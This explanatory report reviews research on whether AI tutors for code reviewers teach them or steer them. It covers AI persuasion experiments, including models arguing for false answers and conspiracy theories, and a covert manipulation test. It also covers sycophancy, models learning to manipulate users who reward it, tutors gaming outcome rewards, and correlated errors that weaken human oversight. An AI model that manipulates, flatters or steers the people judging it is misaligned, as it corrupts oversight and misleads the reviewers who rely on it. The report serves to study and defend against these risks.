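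Deleting the estimates after each lesson would give better protection but waste the reviewer's time. With the numbers in the worked example, a reviewer who had mastered 20 skills would have to give 60 correct answers to bring every estimate back above 0.95, or 120 if the tutor asked only for verdicts. The tutoring trials described earlier tested none of these limits, so nobody knows how much they would reduce learning.

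A leaked estimate does less harm if the weakness it describes no longer exists. When the model shows that a reviewer can't detect a certain flaw, the employer can send code at risk of that flaw to a colleague who can, until the reviewer passes an unassisted test on it. If nobody on the team can detect the flaw, the employer needs an automatic check or an outside expert while the lessons continue.

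## How do conversational AIs change people's minds?

To steer a reviewer, a tutor has to change what the reviewer believes, and it teaches mostly through conversation. Researchers have run large experiments on how well AIs change beliefs in conversation, usually by instructing an AI to argue for a position and asking people for their views before and after. A tutor has a different job, but much of what worked for these AIs was explanation and evidence, which a tutor also needs.

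### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

The experiment closest to tutoring used questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human persuaders earned more when they succeeded. The quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

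| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Sensitivity, d′, if the persuader always argued "sound" | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Criterion, c, if the persuader always argued "sound" | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The last two rows show a hypothetical case that is not from the paper. In it, the quiz answers stand for verdicts on AI output, and the persuader calls every output sound, which is right for sound outputs and wrong for flawed ones. With Claude as the persuader, people would accept 82.4% of sound outputs and catch 55.1% of flaws. They would be much more lenient than people working alone but no better at telling sound outputs from flawed ones, which is what steering means. The values for d′ and c are rough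 because they are calculated from group averages.

If Claude had argued only for right answers, the quiz-takers' accuracy would have risen by 12 points. That wouldn't have shown that Claude had taught them anything, because they had its advice on every question and nobody tested them alone on new questions afterwards. The larger persuasion experiments described below didn't test whether people had become better judges either.

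A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 had similar results. People got 83.6% of questions right when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 75.3% when they answered alone.

Claude's influence faded during the quiz. It began about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Once people had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude on 60.5% of questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of this drop could be because stubborn people are more likely to have that experience, but there was no similar drop with human persuaders. So people can learn to discount an AI that they catch being wrong, though they had many chances to do so here because Claude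 argued for the wrong answer about half of the time.

### Towards the truth and away from it

Persuasion can correct firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each person evidence against their particular theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

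The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told an AI to argue either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions. The truth had an advantage only among the largest changes. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

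People rated the misleading AI more highly. They said it gave them more new information (6.2 on a ten-point scale, against 5.1) and rated its arguments as stronger. One reason may be that they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them. A firm that chose an AI tutor based on its reviewers' feedback could end up with one that misleads them.

Two remedies worked well. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The other remedy was to tell the AI to use only accurate arguments. The share of its claims that were plainly false then fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and it raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points but could still lower belief by 11.0. Some of the remaining rise may have come from true claims that supported a false conclusion. An instruction to be accurate also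 helps only if the AI's information is correct. A tutor that had learned the wrong rule about logins would still teach that rule while following the instruction.

### Why facts persuade, including false ones

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations worked by changing one part of them at a time. Its first experiment had 1,290 believers, who started at about 82 points on the same scale.

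| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| The AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers say the AI will try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly less persuasive than the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so it may have missed smaller effects from the other changes. But an AI that only informs people can change their minds about as much as one that tries to persuade them.

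Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reached a similar conclusion about political opinions after testing 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Of the eight persuasion strategies they tried, telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two strategies borrowed from political campaigning, did worse than that basic instruction.

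Later training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The more persuasive version was also less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Of those claims, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

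The AI's persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from false claims. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, and after controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate ones added anything. An AI that has to produce more claims may run out of accurate ones. Even so, the explanations a learner finds most convincing may also contain the most mistakes.

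In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) pitted AIs against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the AIs still moved opinions 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and looking at what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, they made more factual claims but were not clearly more persuasive.

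When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its advantage over these coached debaters. This suggests that the advantage came mainly from the number of claims, although long, fast replies may also leave people less time to think of objections.

People were bad at noticing when the information was wrong. How strongly they felt that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Their feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Asking reviewers whether they learned from a lesson therefore can't replace testing them.

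Confident wording may matter less. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues linked part of Claude's advantage to words such as "absolutely" and "definitely". But the AIs that beat the debaters used fewer such words than their human rivals.

### How much does personal information add?

A learner model gives a tutor detailed knowledge of one person, which might make the tutor more persuasive as well as more helpful. The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people took part in short debates against either another person or GPT-4. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), describes topics such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment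 and politics.

When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people moved towards its side were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who didn't have it. That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and what the opponent knows. Compared with GPT-4 without the information, the odds were 48.7% higher, but the 95% interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The paper first reported this difference as statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* by Salvi and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in September.

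The much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point with any method, including one that gave the AI each person's opinion and their reasons for it. By contrast, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages matched to people's personality or values did influence them in advertising, politics and health.

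None of these experiments gave an AI a record of which mistakes a person fails to notice. Such a record could be more useful to a persuader than the person's age or politics. The contest with the debaters provides slight evidence of this, because the AIs led human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Even without a learner model, an AI can tailor its arguments to what people tell it. In a second experiment, *Just the Facts* replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the person's stated reasons. The message kept an estimated 79% of the full effect.

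### Influence that people don't notice

In most of these experiments, people could see that the AI was arguing for something. Writing assistants can influence people less openly, by suggesting what to say next. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions people expressed in their text and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

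*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Writers who use an AI assistant search their memory less for their own ideas and spend more time judging and developing the assistant's. A reviewer who lets an AI draft the reasons for a verdict could do the same. They would check whether the AI's reasons sound right, and might never ask who else could download the invoice.

Bias is harder to notice when it matches what people already think. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with an assistant that leaned towards praise or criticism. Those who already agreed with it did not realise it was biased. One writer noticed that most suggestions were negative but assumed the system knew the film was bad. Similarly, a reviewer who is already lenient would probably see nothing odd about a lenient tutor.

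*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, for hidden influence on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial studies, people believed they were testing an investment platform, while the AI had a covert goal of moving their money towards one of two funds. One version of the AI was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A second was given only the goal and was told not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

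On public policy, the AI instructed to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other AI. Both changed people's minds more often than the cards did, but neither was clearly better than the other. On finance, the two AIs differed on only one of the four measures. On health, the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while making people doubt their surroundings was associated with more. These associations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

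A firm therefore can't judge a tutor's influence by counting manipulative phrases in its lessons. The results also differed between subjects and countries, so a good result on investment advice would be weak evidence about code review.

### Do warnings protect people?

General warnings have done little in these experiments. The quiz-takers knew their partner's advice might be unhelpful, but they still did 15 points worse when Claude argued for wrong answers. In *Just the Facts*, telling people the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that writers objected to many of the ways AI distorted their political opinions, but still preferred the AI's text when the researchers made them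 aware of the distortions.

Distrusting AI only partly protects people from being persuaded by it. Pooling three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but those with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points. There is less evidence on whether knowing how AI works protects people, and Liu and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

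Specific information about the AI's actual mistakes has worked better. In the medical-image experiments by Vicente and Matute, telling people how often the AI was wrong reduced the errors they carried over from it. Quiz-takers who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer became harder to persuade. Believers in a conspiracy theory changed their minds when a second conversation explained which claims had been false.

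A warning can also do harm. In *Just the Facts*, the AI argued against conspiracy theories, so a warning that made people resist it would have left them with more false beliefs. Evaluators should therefore check that a warning helps reviewers tell a tutor's good advice from its bad advice, rather than just making them follow less of both.

### What teaching and persuasion have in common

A good tutor relies on most of what made these AIs persuasive. It gives a lot of relevant information, because a reviewer needs facts to understand why a login check doesn't show who owns an invoice. It writes fluently, since a confusing explanation would teach less. It corrects the reviewer's particular misconception and returns to the subject over several lessons so the reviewer remembers it. It may also sound like an expert, and that impression is accurate if it knows more than the reviewer.

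Someone who read only the transcript of a lesson would therefore struggle to tell teaching from persuasion. They could notice threats or flattery, but the AI that simply informed people was as effective at changing their minds as the one that argued. They could recognise the bad lesson about logins only if they already knew that its rule was wrong, in which case they would have little need for the lesson.

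Unlike the persuaders, the tutor in the invoice example made few claims and had the reviewer find the missing check, which should make it harder for a tutor to introduce a false claim. But the steering lesson also opened with a question, and leading questions can draw attention away from a flaw. Requiring tutors to ask questions might reduce steering, but the persuasion experiments didn't test this.

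### From political opinions to code review

Most of these results come from studies of single conversations about an opinion, while an overseer judges many cases over months. Some of the differences make steering less likely. For example, a reviewer can check a tutor's claims about code by running it, which isn't possible for claims about whether a policy is good. But this protects reviewers only if they check. Raters in DeepMind's fact-checking experiments could search the web but still followed the AI's argument to wrong verdicts.

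Feedback from an independent answer key should also protect reviewers, since it would show them when the tutor's rule had failed. But it might work slowly, because reviewers would have far fewer reasons to doubt a tutor that is wrong about one case in 20 than the quiz-takers had to doubt Claude.

A tutor's influence could fade or build up over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted better, at least for two months. If a single lesson wears off, a wrong rule may too. But a tutor would repeat its lessons, which could renew the effect each time, and reviewers would practise what it taught them on real code. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset with over 30,000 turns of repeated persuasive conversations, may help show whether such effects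 build up, although it concerns opinions, not skills.

New reviewers may be easier to steer than voters. Most people have some opinion about immigration or taxes and have heard arguments from both sides. Someone new to security has no view on ownership checks and may hear about them only from the tutor. Experienced reviewers can draw on more knowledge to resist persuasion, and accountability for a release may make them more careful than paid survey participants. But paying people for accuracy is weak protection on its own, since the quiz-takers also earned more for right answers.

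The researchers instructed most of these AIs to take a side. A tutor without such instructions might make some reviewers too lenient and others too strict, with no overall bias, unless its training rewarded it for pushing one way. The models also differ from those an employer would use today. Newer ones may argue better, but some refuse more requests. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. Such refusals would not protect a reviewer from a tutor's unintentional mistakes.

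Changing what people say they believe doesn't always change what they do. In the same study, people whom the AI had talked into a conspiracy theory barely changed what they wrote in mock social media posts. But Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI raise money for Save the Children, and people donated 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus when the AI asked than when professional fundraisers did. A reviewer's verdict is more like the donation, because it is an action the reviewer has to take anyway.

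Finally, tutors teach general rules, while the persuaders mostly argued about single claims. Even so, in an exploratory analysis, people whom the AI had convinced of one conspiracy theory also came to believe more strongly in others it had never mentioned. A rule such as "a login check is enough" is likewise meant to carry over to new cases.

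## Why might a tutor steer when nobody intends it?

A tutor could push its learners in one direction even if nobody told it to take a side. Its training may reward it for changing what learners find acceptable, or it may teach them its own mistakes. When one tutor teaches a whole team, reviewers who used to catch one another's errors may all start making the same ones.

### When lessons change the learner's standard

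Suppose a firm trains its tutor to get high ratings from the code reviewers it teaches. Each rating depends on the lesson and on the reviewer's standard, which includes everything that affects how they judge it, such as what they believe about logins. But the lessons also change that standard. If π is the tutor's way of teaching, θ(π) is the standard reviewers end up with and R is their rating, then training tries to maximise

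J(π) = R(π, θ(π))

A small change in teaching affects this reward in two ways:

dJ/dπ = ∂R/∂π + (∂R/∂θ)(dθ/dπ)

Here ∂R/∂π is the gain from lessons that better suit the reviewers' existing standard, and (∂R/∂θ)(dθ/dπ) is the gain from changing that standard. The training algorithm follows their sum and doesn't distinguish between them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general form of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each action an AI takes can change the standard by which a person judges the next one, so a developer has to choose whether to judge the AI by the person's standard at the start, at each step or at the end.

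In a hypothetical course, a reviewer gives every honest lesson 6 out of 10. A misleading tutor instead begins by teaching that a login check settles everything. The reviewer doubts this and gives the lesson 3, but is then persuaded, finds the later lessons easy, and gives each of them 9. The honest tutor leads 6 to 3 after one lesson, the two are level at 12 after two, and the misleading tutor leads 21 to 18 after three. If the reviewer instead rates the whole course at the end, the misleading tutor leads from the first lesson, because the persuaded reviewer now thinks that lesson was good too. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this last case, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

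Rewarding the tutor for only one lesson at a time would remove the incentive in the lesson-by-lesson version of this example, but it could create others. For instance, a system rewarded only for immediate attention has no reason to avoid clickbait, even though clickbait loses trust later. Judging everything by the reviewer's initial standard would give the tutor no credit for teaching things a beginner can't yet appreciate. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either left an incentive for unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious.

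A firm could instead reward the tutor when reviewers later agree with its verdicts. But if the tutor is right about 90% of yes-or-no items, a reviewer with perfect judgment would agree with it 90% of the time, while one who copied it would always agree. The tutor would therefore be rewarded more for teaching reviewers to copy it than for teaching them to judge well.

### Choosing between tutors is also a kind of training

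Even if training uses only the immediate result of each lesson, the firm may restore the incentive to steer through how it chooses between tutors. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like or by making them more predictable.

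The researchers built two simple tests in which an algorithm could do better by changing its future inputs. Standard short-sighted algorithms almost never did so. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. With this loop, the algorithms often learned to change their inputs, although the measure of success stayed the same. In a simulated news service, the outer loop made predictions improve faster and readers' interests change more.

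A firm that tries several tutors and keeps the ones its reviewers like best runs a similar outer loop. Because these simulations were small and were designed so that recommendations would change readers, they don't show how large the effect would be in practice. Rotating the copies between environments, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused, worked in the two simple tests but not in the news service.

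### Sycophancy

Two studies from 2024, neither involving tutors, suggested that language models can learn to mislead people when developers train them for approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed nothing unusual. Wen and colleagues found that training for approval made wrong answers more convincing to real people, although the later doubts about their setup apply here too.

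Later research has focused on sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. People tend to like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again than those who used a less agreeable model.

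Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with probability p. Let Δ be the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user, and let β be the strength of the training. For weak training,

change in the probability of agreeing ≈ β × p(1 − p) × Δ

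If p is 0.2, Δ is 1 and β is 0.5, the model becomes about 8 percentage points more likely to agree. If correcting the user earns more reward on average, Δ is negative and the same training makes the model less sycophantic. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief changes little either way.

The researchers then measured Δ with publicly available reward models. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers earned more reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Selecting for approval therefore doesn't always favor sycophancy, but it does on a large minority of questions.

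Shapira and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer answers that contain it. Reviewers who rate their own tutor are in this position. For example, a reviewer who thinks a login check is enough would be rating the lesson that contradicts this belief.

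But training for approval can't be the whole explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Even the earliest versions leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answer when the user objected to it, while every later version changed its answer more often. Changing the reward might therefore help a tutor keep to its corrections when a reviewer objects, but it would not necessarily stop the tutor's verdict from shifting when a reviewer opens with "I think this is fine, because they have to log in."

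Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors on misconceptions in six subjects. Simulated students defended their mistakes by using advanced jargon out of context, appealing to authority ("my notes say I'm right") or asking the tutor to spare their feelings. Both models sometimes endorsed the misconception. GPT-5.2 gave in more often to appeals to authority and feelings than to jargon, while Claude was notably vulnerable to jargon. These models are no longer the newest, and *Check My Work?* (2025) found that more capable models tend to be less sycophantic. It can also be hard to tell from a transcript whether a tutor has corrected a student gently or given in.

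A sycophantic tutor mostly leaves lenient reviewers lenient and strict ones strict, while making both more confident. But it steers in one direction when its learners share a misconception, as beginners often do. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) also describes how students may defer to an AI's feedback without realising that it depends on their own earlier answers. A reviewer could then mistake feedback shaped by their own guess for an independent opinion.

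### Flaws that the tutor and the model both miss

A tutor with no incentive to please anyone can still pass on its own mistakes, or leave out a kind of flaw that it doesn't recognise. The omission matters most when the model under review misses the same kind of flaw.

Error consistency, an existing measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, allows for the agreement one would expect by chance:

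κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. Suppose the tutor and the model under review each miss 10 of the same 100 flaws. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss about one flaw, and expected agreement would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they both miss seven, observed agreement is 0.94 and κ is 0.67.

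*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) refined this measure by accounting for which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was. It found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Buying the tutor from another supplier may therefore help less than it seems to.

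They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A tutor might similarly teach reviewers to overrate models like itself.

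In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more when the two made different mistakes. This is a reason to choose a tutor whose errors differ from those of the model under review, although people may not learn in the same way. The results are correlations from models that are now old, and the study compared mistakes using multiple-choice questions.

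Lessons can make reviewers better overall without helping them catch the flaws that both the tutor and the code-writing model fail to recognise. Suppose seven of 100 flawed pieces of code contain such a flaw. Before the lessons, reviewers catch 60% of both kinds of flaw. Afterwards they catch 90% of the other 93, but still 60% of the seven. The number missed falls from 40 to about 12, but the share of misses that neither model recognises rises from 7% to 23%. If developers then train the code-writing model on the reviewers' verdicts, the training will discourage these flaws much less than the ones reviewers now catch.

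### Many reviewers with one tutor

Combining several reviewers' ratings helps less when they share mistakes. Suppose n reviewers each rate an output, their errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average rating is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For k independent reviewers it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

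k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine reviewers count as nine independent reviewers if ρ is 0, five if ρ is 0.1 and only 1.8 if ρ is 0.5. Hiring more people doesn't solve the problem, because k, the equivalent number of independent reviewers, can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers count as fewer than two independent ones. For the same reason, a reward model trained on thousands of ratings can average out individual raters' random mistakes but will learn the mistakes they share.

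*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) found that advice from an AI made people's choices more alike. Individuals became more accurate, but they lost some of the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. In simulations based on these experiments, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it. Personalising the advice reduced the harm. The study tested advice, not teaching, so it doesn't show how much a tutor would raise the correlation between its learners' errors. A lesson could affect people for longer than advice does, but it could also teach them to notice when the AI is wrong.

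Shared training can also correct mistakes that people have in common even without an AI. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues mostly used simple tests, a weakness that a lesson could have corrected. The table shows how often a majority of nine reviewers would miss a flaw, given how often each reviewer misses it.

| Each reviewer misses | Majority misses, independent errors | Majority misses, identical errors |
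| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 2% | 20% |

Suppose reviewers' errors are independent until a tutor reduces each reviewer's chance of missing a flaw to 20% but makes all their errors identical. If each reviewer missed the flaw 60% of the time before, the majority's misses fall from 73% to 20%. If each missed it 30% of the time, the majority's misses double from 10% to 20%, even though every reviewer has improved. Shared training therefore helps most with flaws that nearly everyone overlooks, and it can do harm where a varied group was already good at catching flaws.

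When only one person checks each output, correlated errors don't change the average number of missed flaws, but they make a gap easier for an attacker to exploit.

### Rewarding what learners can do alone

A developer could reward the tutor only for how well its learners do on an unassisted test with an independent answer key. The tutor would then be rewarded for changing a reviewer's standard only if the change made the reviewer's verdicts more accurate. Wen and colleagues found some support for this idea in a related setting. When they trained models on whether answers were correct, instead of on a stand-in for human approval, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

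Developers of AI tutors have moved toward rewarding tutors for students' results. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewarded a tutor partly for whether a simulated student's next reply was correct. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewarded success in solving the problem, which a tutor could achieve by giving away the solution.

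Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tested the simulated student on a new version of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said. If p₀ is the student's chance of solving the new problem before the lesson and p₁ the chance afterwards, the basic reward for an improvement was

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

A tutor trained on this reward alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, even though doing so no longer raised the reward. It produced the same learning gain as a version penalised for giving away solutions, so training did not discourage this. The full method penalised any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false. But it also trained the tutor not to withdraw help gradually, because the benefit of that would have appeared only after the single problem used in training.

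Harmful lessons could survive in the same way if the test doesn't penalise them. A tutor might make reviewers lenient towards a kind of flaw that the answer key leaves out, or towards code from the tutor's own supplier if the test includes none of it. Scoring by the share of correct verdicts can even encourage steering, because more lenient reviewers can score higher when most test items are sound.

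The answer key may also be less independent than it seems. Macina and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the new problems and check its own answers. They used a Qwen model to judge whether the tutors, which were also Qwen models, had said anything false. That may be good enough for mathematics, but in code review the judge could miss the same errors as the tutor and approve a false lesson about security.

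Training also takes far more lessons than real reviewers could take part in, so developers use simulated learners, and the tutor learns what works on them. The student in Macina and colleagues' training was a small language model that never changed between lessons. In a small chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) compared a simulator trained on real students with GPT-5.4 playing a student. The trained simulator produced a tutor that people rated as more accurate, more helpful and better at personalising its guidance. A tutor trained on a poor simulation of a reviewer might learn a trick that works on the simulation but teaches real reviewers nothing, or teaches them something false.

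## How could tutoring be built and tested so that it teaches without steering?

A tutor may have mistakes that nobody has noticed, however its developer trains it. An employer can still organise the lessons to expose those mistakes before they do much damage. A programme for the code reviewer could have six steps.

| Step | Failure it guards against | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practise on planted flaws with an independent answer key | Learning the tutor's mistakes | Expert time to write and check items |
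| Give a verdict and locate the flaw before any help | Following the tutor's verdict | A minute or more per item, and some irritation |
| See evidence and hints before any answer | Taking an answer without working it out | Slower lessons |
| See the answer key | Keeping a wrong idea, whether the reviewer's or the tutor's | Each item works only once |
| Get less help as skill grows | Dependence | More mistakes in practice |
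| Take tests without AI at intervals | Mistaking the tutor's skill for the reviewer's | Paid hours away from real work |

Researchers have tested versions of most of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have tested the whole programme.

### Practice items and their answer key

The employer starts with code it has good reason to think is sound and plants flaws in some copies. For example, an engineer could take a safe version of the invoice code and delete the condition that limits the database query to the caller's own records. The engineer then writes a short script that logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice. If the script gets the file from the altered copy but not from the original, that confirms the flaw without relying on the tutor's judgment. Confirming that the original has no other flaws is harder, so somebody has to check it carefully.

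Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues built similar material for an experiment with 29 developers, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). Two of the researchers and a professional developer reviewed 12 short programs, and the team then planted 48 problems in them.

Software can do some of the work of planting flaws for reviewers to find. *A Laboratory Experiment on Using Different Financial-Incentivization Schemes in Software-Engineering Experimentation* (2022) planted bugs with mutation operators, which make small standard changes to code. *BugSpotter* (2024) found that debugging exercises written by language models were about as hard for students as an instructor's, though the instructor's bugs may have been slightly more natural. A model that plants flaws should not also be the tutor, because reviewers would then practise only on flaws that the tutor can produce.

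Planted flaws can also be too easy to recognise. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to train and test their screeners. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners can tell that some of the images are artificial, and others show weapons where they would be so easy to find that no terrorist would put them there. An employer can reduce this problem by including real flaws from its own past code, where a later fix shows what was wrong.

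A practice question can also require more than a verdict. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) proposes asking which of several changes would alter the right answer. The reviewer might have to choose which change would make the invoice code safe: longer passwords, encrypted files, a record of every download, or a query limited to the caller's own invoices. The reviewer can't answer this by copying a verdict that the code is unsafe. Trattner has tested the idea only in simulations.

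### Committing before seeing advice

The reviewer then calls the code flawed or sound, or says they can't tell, and marks the line responsible. The tutor responds only after that.

Seeing an AI's opinion first can make people much less accurate when that opinion is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

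An AI's opinion also affects where people look. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from a ChatGPT review mostly commented on the places it had pointed out. They found more minor problems than they did without it, but did not find more of the serious ones. Even a review that listed every planted problem saved no time, because the developers still had to check each comment.

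Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before following an AI. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People without AI got 49%, so the designs recovered less than half of the loss. The three designs did not differ clearly. People also tended to like and trust the AI more when they did worse on the questions it got wrong.

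Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage in committing first in a trial with 70 American doctors. The doctors scored 82% on diagnostic cases when they gave their own assessment first and 85% when they saw GPT-4's first, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors with only conventional resources scored 75%, lower than both groups.

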